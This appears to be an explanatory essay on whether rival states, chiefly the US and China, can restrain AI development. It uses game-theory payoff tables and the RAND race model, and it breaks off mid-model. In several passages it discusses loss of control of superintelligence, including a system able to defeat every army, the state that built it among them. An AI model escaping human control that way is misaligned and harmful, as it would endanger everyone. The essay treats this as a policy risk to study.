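# Whether states can restrain AI development while they race

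## What restraint would mean and why states race

Restraint in artificial intelligence is any deliberate limit on how fast, how far or for what purposes people develop the technology. A company can adopt such a limit alone, and a government can impose one on the companies under its laws. Restraint is harder between rival states, because each may think that AI is moving too fast for anyone to manage and still press on for fear of what the other would do with the extra time. The main case is the United States and China. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* described both as racing to build stronger models while voicing worries about them.

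Companies do most of the building. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier (the most capable models at a given moment) as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of firms train competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. From 2023 to about the start of 2026, every frontier model was American and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. The gap looked narrow in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third in a global ranking, but it looks wider now. In early December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary on the renewed American lead, reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Some of that difference reflects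 harder tests introduced to the index in late October; the same Chinese model ranked fourth on the previous version. The United States leads, probably by months, though the size of the lead depends a good deal on the test.

### Forms of restraint

The mildest form of restraint is pacing, which means slowing development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. A government might, for instance, cap how much computing power a company may add each year. Pacing would delay AI capabilities but would not permanently prohibit any of them.

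A capability ceiling limits how far development goes rather than how fast. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how much more capable than people their systems may become. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the ceiling would rise as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Because the ceiling would rise only when these conditions were met, it would also partly limit the speed of development. The proposal suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty.

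A moratorium halts a defined kind of development for a time or until someone meets a condition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a call from scientists and public figures to prohibit the development of superintelligence, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The institute's definition of superintelligence covers systems that outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". The prohibition would stand until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a moratorium "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.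 Whether the proposal is called a moratorium matters less than how it defines what is banned, because two governments could argue for years over whether a given model meets the institute's definition.

Limits on military use restrict what armed forces do with AI without restricting the technology itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from CNAS, a Washington think tank on security policy, describes how states have controlled weapons in the past by denying others the underlying technology, banning development or production, capping numbers, or regulating use in war. It describes a ban on all military AI as likely infeasible, because the same technology has countless civilian uses, and rules for particular applications as more promising. One such rule would be that a human must authorise every nuclear launch, which two states could adopt without delaying the training of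 any AI model.

Finally, deployment limits govern where and how fast people put existing AI systems to use. A government might keep AI out of medical diagnosis until regulators approve it, or restrict how quickly firms replace staff with software. Companies also limit deployment themselves. Gul recounts that ByteDance paused the worldwide rollout of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after film studios threatened to sue.

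The difference between limits on deployment and limits on development, which restrict the building of more capable systems, matters for interpreting much of the later evidence. A company can train a successor while a rollout is paused, and a government can restrict AI in its labour market or news media while funding the next generation of models, without contradiction. The incentives also differ. A state that limits deployment bears most of the burden at home, can see the results, and can lift the rule when it likes. A state that limits development risks falling behind a rival and must worry about laboratories it cannot see into. Slowing the spread of chatbots or driverless taxis is therefore only weak evidence that a government would slow frontier training.

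Development and deployment are not fully separate. Revenue from deployed products pays for development. Companies also use their models internally to write the code and run the experiments that lead to the next model, and one argument is that this internal use may become the most important factor in the competition. A rule against releasing a model to the public would not affect that use, so a government that wanted to slow development would have to regulate what companies do internally.

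### Why states race

States race partly for security. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, of which the "dominance doctrine" gives the strongest reason to hurry. It holds that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend mainly on how good one's existing systems are, so a small lead would grow each month until nobody could close it. The leader would use its advantage to build weapons, perhaps missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation. It could then disarm the rival with little loss to itself. Holders of the doctrine call this position a decisive strategic advantage.

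The early steps have some support. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because AI helps with the research, but adds that there is not yet enough evidence of a structural gap between the two countries. The military steps remain conjecture, but a defence ministry could act on them without being convinced, as long as it thinks them likely enough that coming second looks intolerable.

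Economic gain is a second motive. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite estimates of up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year for AI's worldwide economic value. They list influence over standards and access to new markets among the rewards for getting there first. Economic gain alone is a weaker reason to fear coming second, since a country can adopt technology invented elsewhere. It may also lead the rivals to pursue different strategies. Gul contrasts American attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the cognitive work people do) with a Chinese emphasis on practical applications and on spreading AI through the economy. If that is right, a limit on development would constrain American strategy more, while a limit on deployment would have more effect on China's.

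Fear of a rival's lead comes partly from the race itself. Each government that accelerates gives the other a reason to do the same, even if neither wanted to begin. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less safe, the other responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues note that the dilemma is especially sharp when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones, and with AI the two are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in foreign software. A data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether its machines are designing vaccines or planning an attack, so a government that builds one as a precaution cannot easily prove it.

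The other two camps that Amadori and colleagues describe see the race quite differently. In the extinction doctrine, people will probably lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so winning is worth little or nothing. In the replacement doctrine, AI automates a great deal of work but gives no state a decisive weapon, so coming second is a survivable setback. The camps disagree about what each outcome of the race is worth, and game theory can help show how much these disagreements matter.

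### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. Here the players are countries A and B. Each chooses to restrain or to race without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950, each side does best if only it races and worst if only the other side does.

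| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each country gets 2, though each would get 3 if both restrained. A promise to restrain does not help, because it doesn't change the payoffs and each country still gains by breaking it.

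Suppose each government concludes that it might lose control of a system built in a rush, so racing alone is worth 2 to it instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A now prefers restraint, with a payoff of 3 against 2 for racing. If B races, A still prefers to race, 2 against 1. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, which makes it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Neither side wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, but each wants to avoid being the only one that stopped. Abraham and colleagues find the same switch in their model of an AI race, where it depends on whether the shared danger from racing outweighs the expected gain from getting ahead.

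Whether A should restrain depends on *p*, the probability, in A's judgement, that B will restrain. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while racing gives 2 whatever B does, so A should restrain if *p* is above one half. If restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the expected payoff of restraint is 8*p* − 5, and A should restrain only if *p* is above 87.5%. Two governments can therefore both prefer mutual restraint, know that they both prefer it, and still race because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain.

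The third game is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. It has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, except that the payoff for mutual racing drops from 2 to 0, so a head-to-head race is worse than any other outcome, even losing.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

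A does best to race if B restrains (4 against 3) and to restrain if B races (1 against 0). The game has two equilibria in which each side settles on one choice, and in both of them one country races while the other restrains. Each government therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never yield. If both commit themselves to racing, each gets 0, the worst payoff.

Real governments may have different payoffs from one another. Suppose A's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma and B's are those of the trust dilemma. B would prefer to restrain if A did the same, but A will race whatever B does. B can work this out and races too, so a strong enough desire to win in one state can make both race.

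### Playing more than once

These games last one round, but states deal with each other year after year, and repetition can support cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma. In a strategy called grim trigger, each side restrains until the other races, and then races for good. With the numbers above, a state that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the state gives each round a weight *d* relative to the one before, those losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is one half or more. A state that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one therefore does at least as well by restraining.

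That calculation assumes that the victim notices cheating at once. If cheating goes unseen for a second round, the cheat collects the extra payoff twice and the required weight rises to about 0.71. If nobody ever notices, no degree of patience is enough. Restraint also fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both race in it. They therefore race in the round before it too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. AI development may also have a last round. Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as a single event that ends the game, though neither side knows in which round it will come.

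### Three meanings of "feasible"

People who argue over whether restraint is feasible often mean different things by "feasible". They may mean that states would want the limit, preferring that both sides keep it rather than neither. All three tables assume this preference. But a government confident of winning might prefer an open race to mutual restraint, and better inspections would not change that.

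They may mean instead that states could trust the limit. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma make that trust difficult, and verification is meant to help by letting one party check that another keeps an agreement. CNAS draws a similar distinction between the desirability and feasibility of a limit in its study of arms control. It counts clear lines, the ability to verify, a small number of necessary parties and the practical capacity to comply as parts of feasibility. For example, states in the early twentieth century agreed to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but found the limits hard to keep once they were fighting.

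A limit is feasible in the remaining sense if a government could carry it out at home against the companies, ministries and armed forces that would lose by it. The tables leave out this difficulty because they treat each country as a single player. To slow frontier AI development, the American government would have to restrict perhaps three companies. The Chinese government would have to restrict dozens, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm that entered the field only in June 2026 and, by Gul's account, trained its model without chips from Nvidia, the American supplier.

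## The case that rivalry rules restraint out

People who think rivalry rules restraint out often agree that advanced AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of them. According to Aalborg University, he worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, lost his job in April 2024 after raising security concerns, and then founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected "extreme safety risks" and thought the United States might need to delay for six months at a critical moment, but he called the hope of a safety treaty with China "fanciful".

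Aschenbrenner's first premise is that the winner's advantage would be enormous. In the 1991 Gulf War, by his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people while killing 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this disparity to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Superintelligence might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage as the coalition had. He thinks this advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors.

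Next, he argues that a follower could not catch up. This is the dominance doctrine's point about AI that does AI research, and he thinks a lead of a few months might be the difference between roughly human-level AI and something far beyond it. Others in the industry have made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic investor pitch that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who compared the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs.

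On this view, a treaty would fail because cheating is easy and the reward for it is too great. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on AI resembles an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, under which a few hidden bombs would give one side a decisive advantage. A state that secretly resumed AI work could likewise soon overpower those that had stopped. He contrasts this with the arms cuts of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a secret crash programme would not have let either side disarm the other. Anthropic, which favours a coordinated slowdown, accepts much of this argument. The company wrote in a June 2026 report that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

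The remaining premise is that China will not stop. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. He thought it could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal American algorithms. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) add that China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations.

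Aschenbrenner leaves room for restraint after the race. He wants a coalition of democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that China will lose. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. His argument therefore rules out restraint only between rivals who both still hope to win.

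James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on economic growth. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an opposing essay, quotes his 2025 warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (2025), he opposed any "preemptive pause" and wanted faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors. But he also wanted the US government to start talking to China about superintelligence immediately. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind.

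American officials took a similar position in 2025. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes a speech in which President Trump declared that America would win the AI race. In an interview that Pethokoukis reproduces, a journalist asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

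Some opponents of limits also dismiss the danger. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls the case for a ban speculation and says that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind. This position is easier to defend than Aschenbrenner's, because he has to show that racing is the better choice even though it may end in disaster.

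### RAND's model of the race

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows how much each premise matters. Two countries choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and that first mover receives a payoff *A* (the letters now stand for payoffs, not countries). The second mover receives *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Whenever either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers the added risk of misuse, loss of control and war.

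Suppose the rival has chosen baseline development. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating is better when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain in the odds of coming first multiplied by the winner's advantage.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. Both countries then incur *c* whether or not the other country accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect that country's choice. Baseline development gives it *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* and acceleration gives it 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is always positive. When the inequality above holds, each country therefore accelerates whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left side of the inequality,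 mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the game is a trust dilemma.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* 20, *x* 0.3 and *c* 10. Accelerating alone raises expected winnings by 0.2 × 80 = 16 and costs 10.

| RAND model with these numbers | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though each would have had 60 if both had held back. But modest changes to the numbers reverse the result. If the second mover gets 60 instead of 20, a country gains only 8 by accelerating, which is less than *c*. The gain is also 8 if *x* is 0.4, because accelerating then improves the odds less. And if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 on this scale, *c* reaches 16 if racing adds just 1.6 percentage points to its probability. Defenders of mutual restraint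 mostly argue that *c* is larger than 16, which would make the race a trust dilemma.

### The race over several rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. The countries then collect the returns on partial progress and choose again. If each has to pick one speed and keep it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

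((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

Here *C* is what each country earns per round while both hold back, and *F* is what a country earns per round by accelerating alone. With the numbers above and *p* at 0.9, *C* has to exceed *F* by about 0.67. That is a small amount, but in most businesses a country would normally expect *F* to exceed *C*, because its companies would be accelerating while their foreign competitors held back.

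Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to the other, as in grim trigger. Suppose for simplicity that the returns on partial progress are the same at either speed. A country that cheats bears the cost *c* whenever AGI arrives. If AGI arrives at once, the country's own acceleration imposes the cost, and if it arrives later, both countries will be accelerating by then. Cheating improves the country's odds only in the round before its rival responds, so it is worthwhile only if 16(1 − *p*) is more than 10, meaning that AGI has a better than 62.5% chance of arriving in that round. If the chance is 10% per round, cheating has to go unnoticed for ten rounds to be worthwhile.

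Aschenbrenner would reject two of the assumptions behind this apparent support for restraint. In the model, accelerating does not bring AGI any closer, because *p* stays the same whatever the countries do. A round of cheating also leaves no lasting lead, because the odds return to 50–50 as soon as the rival responds. If a country that starts late cannot catch up, the threat of grim trigger will not deter its rival from cheating.

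The paper lists several other simplifications. Both countries have the same payoffs, the same information and the same view of the risks, and someone is certain to build AGI. The cost *c* is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a second racer adds another 20 to the shared cost. Mutual acceleration is then worth 30 to each country, while a country that holds back alone still gets 34. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, in which a country that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back.

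So the model shows only that rivalry rules restraint out when the winner's advantage is large, accelerating makes a state much more likely to win, and the added danger is small by comparison.

### How well the premises hold

The evidence on whether leads last is mixed. A 2026 Stanford study found that China had "nearly erased" the American lead in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The American lead has since grown again. China's gains fit poorly with the prediction in Anthropic's investor pitch that nobody can catch up, but that prediction concerns a time when AI does most of the work of AI research, so earlier changes in the lead cannot refute it. They do show that a lead of a few months has not yet been decisive.

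They also pose a problem for Aschenbrenner's own plan. He wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety and that a two-year lead would leave enough. If the American lead is several months, then on his reasoning the United States may be too far ahead to accept a treaty but not far enough ahead to slow down for safety.

It is also unclear what a winner would do with its victory. In *Winning Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern complains that supporters of the race have no plan for this, and points to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow before the Soviet Union could catch up. Gwern writes that this might have preserved the American monopoly but was never going to happen. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal, but China's leaders would have to trust the promises of a state that could soon disarm them. They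 would have a strong reason to act before it could, and Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, and they expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance. A larger prize therefore also makes the race more dangerous, an effect the RAND model does not capture because it treats *A* and *c* as independent.

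Dodge and Hochberg's evidence on whether China would stop comes from trade, where a country that breaks a rule can profit at its partner's expense. But a country that broke a limit on superintelligence might lose control of what it built. The trade record is a reason to insist on verification, but it is weaker evidence of whether China's leaders would want such a limit. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race*, dismissed the belief that China will press on if America slows down as "complete BS". That is only his opinion. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China does not appear to be making the all-out effort that Aschenbrenner told his readers to assume.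 However, Brookings attributes much of the difference to American export controls and a shortage of capital, so low spending is weak evidence that China would be willing to stop.

Finally, the argument is much stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. Pethokoukis warns of the advantage China would gain if the United States stopped alone, but most people who want a pause want a mutual one, as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out. The essay also estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost American companies perhaps 1–2%, when they had ten times as much compute as China. If that is roughly right, a late start is no reason to reject mild rules.

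### Whether being first is what counts

A different objection is that countries gain power from AI by using it, and the first to build a model may not be the first to benefit. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. Small models that need little compute can run many of these machines. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby argues that armies, governments and companies are slow to absorb new technology, so having the best model in a laboratory is only part of what a country needs. In the RAND model, this would raise *B* and make restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they combine the gains from developing AI with the gains from spreading it.

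Aschenbrenner replies that the most dangerous uses need very little diffusion. He thinks the first superintelligent systems could disable older armed forces by hacking them before anyone had deployed the technology widely. Some evidence supports this. Goldstein reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks that experts had believed secure. A laboratory can also use its best model for AI research without waiting for customers to adopt it. The diffusion objection is therefore strong against the idea that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world economy, but much weaker against the fear of a sudden attack.

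Beall (2025) made a similar distinction when he told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and another to superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson, writing in Lawfare in May 2026, object that an AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. This is plainly true of the commercial race. The race to superintelligence would have a finish line only if AI research reached a point where a small lead became permanent.

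### Whether firms invented the race

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out assumptions behind the strong version of the race, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. These include that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader can then keep its advantage indefinitely. He grants that such a change is plausible at some point, but he objects to the rhetoric about the race. Critics of this kind suspect that talk of a race suits companies that want money and light regulation.

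Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces some of that history. In 2021 a national commission on AI warned that the United States was not ready for Chinese competition. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members were industry insiders. The commission recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake, since his fund invests in AI.

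The argument may still be right despite this objection. The commission also asked for tighter export controls on chip-making equipment, which cost American manufacturers sales. And a race that began as a sales pitch can become real through the security dilemma. But the objection does show that some of the pressure comes from beliefs that governments could check and revise.

Pethokoukis has begun to question his doubts about an intentional slowdown in AI. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026) he explained that he had doubted it would happen partly because of competition with China, but also because of political polarisation, AI's economic promise and the Trump administration's inability to manage such a large effort. By August 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". He wondered whether such letters, together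 with warnings from chief executives and a backlash against data centres, might produce a slowdown, though he still wants AI progress to continue.

### Preparing to ride it out

Someone can accept the case against restraint without concluding that the United States should race as hard as it can. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND researchers, propose *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first. The strategy does not try to win the race or limit its pace. They took the idea from the Cold War, when similar developments helped to stabilise the nuclear rivalry.

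In the RAND model, a country that can survive coming second has a higher *B*. Raising *B* from 20 to 60 in the example above made mutual restraint an equilibrium. Preparing to survive coming second, a policy for people who have given up on limits, could therefore make limits easier to agree on, provided both countries did it. It would do much less about loss of control, because a country can prepare for a rival's weapons and still be unable to stop an AI system that nobody directs. It could also backfire if China mistook the new defences for preparations to attack.

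## The case that restraint serves each state's own interest

A government could hold back out of self-interest alone if a race endangered the winner as well as the loser. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it would. They assume, as Aschenbrenner does, that the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other military, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. States have little reason to race unless these assumptions hold, but Katzke and Futerman argue that under them a state that races risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

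### The dangers of winning

War could come before anyone finishes building superintelligence. A nuclear power that is about to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the leader might avoid this. The follower might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the leader need not race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but that seems hopeless for a project so large. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a later version of the argument, compares the $100–500 billion promised to the Stargate data-centre project with about $30 billion, adjusted for inflation, for the Manhattan Project. Finally,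 the follower might refrain from attacking because it still expects to win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on the overall odds of losing control of superintelligence, but they argue that if it would give a state a decisive advantage over its rivals, losing control is both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. AI would also have to improve so fast that rivals could not respond, which would give engineers little time to work out how to control each new system.

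Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens that it gives their country over its rivals. A coup would become much easier, and a project run quickly and in secret would leave little room for public oversight. The threat to liberal democracy is a reason for Washington to hesitate, but not for Beijing, since China is not a liberal democracy.

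The argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner because it uses his own premises, but it is weaker as a general case for restraint. If superintelligence would not be decisive, both the prize and the dangers are smaller, and the two countries could go on competing for economic gain.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) base their case for restraint less on the threat of a deliberate attack. Their three risks are war, losing the race and losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. But they see other ways for a race to cause a war, even if nobody builds superintelligence. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count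 missiles, so two rivals may disagree about which is stronger and both expect to win. In a crisis, even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make each quick to fire.

Aschenbrenner claims that a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government then uses that time for safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

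### Changing the payoffs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it should hold back if *p* is above one ninth. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

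Another example is less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as loss of control, it will build. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% before restraint became the safer choice.

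In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing, then change one payoff at a time until they reach the trust dilemma.

| Payoff to one country | Racing view | Dangers added | Dominance doubted | Benefits of cooperation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
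| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangers lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They include misuse of AI that works as intended and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Better technical control would not prevent either. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests that reveal a dangerous model do little good if competitive pressure keeps the company from stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

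Next, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Dominance may also require a very large lead, and the rapid AI self-improvement that could produce one makes any government less likely to stay in control. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because the two countries could work together on safety and would be less likely to fight.

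Only this last change produces a trust dilemma. Before it, a country whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, and a country whose rival races still does better by racing. The conclusion therefore depends on benefits of cooperation that the two countries would still have to secure, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to estimate how likely the countries are to secure them. But they may also overstate the payoff from racing alone, because they count the dangers only when both countries race. A country racing alone could also lose control of what it builds. If that danger lowered its payoff below 3, the game would be a trust dilemma without any special benefits from cooperation.

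*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this calculation. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. A country that builds alone gets a victory worth *V* unless it loses control, which happens with probability *r* and costs both countries *D*. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*. This is negative, so that each country prefers to hold back if the other does, when

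*r* > *V*/(*V* + *D*).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, restraint makes sense when the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only if catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

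How bad defeat would be does not appear in the inequality, because a country whose rival is not building superintelligence does not have to build it to avoid defeat. But it does affect how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back. Suppose victory is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9 and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If defeat is worth −1, a country should hold back when it is at least 63% sure that its rival will too, and that threshold rises to 77% if defeat is worth −3.

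The outcome depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the two sabotage each other, although cooperation would give the highest economic growth. It is easier to show that a trust dilemma is possible than to find out how much each government would have to fear loss of control before it held back.

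### The model of Roussel and colleagues

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate that amount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the paper behind the essay *The Selfish Moratorium*. The paper extends the RAND model's comparison of danger and prize to countries of unequal strength. It reuses letters from the RAND model with different meanings.

Two countries each choose to race or to pause, and one of them then builds superintelligence. If the winner keeps control of it, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. The safety level *s* is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a win by a racing country carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

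The capability gap Δ measures how far the leader is ahead, and σ measures uncertainty. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

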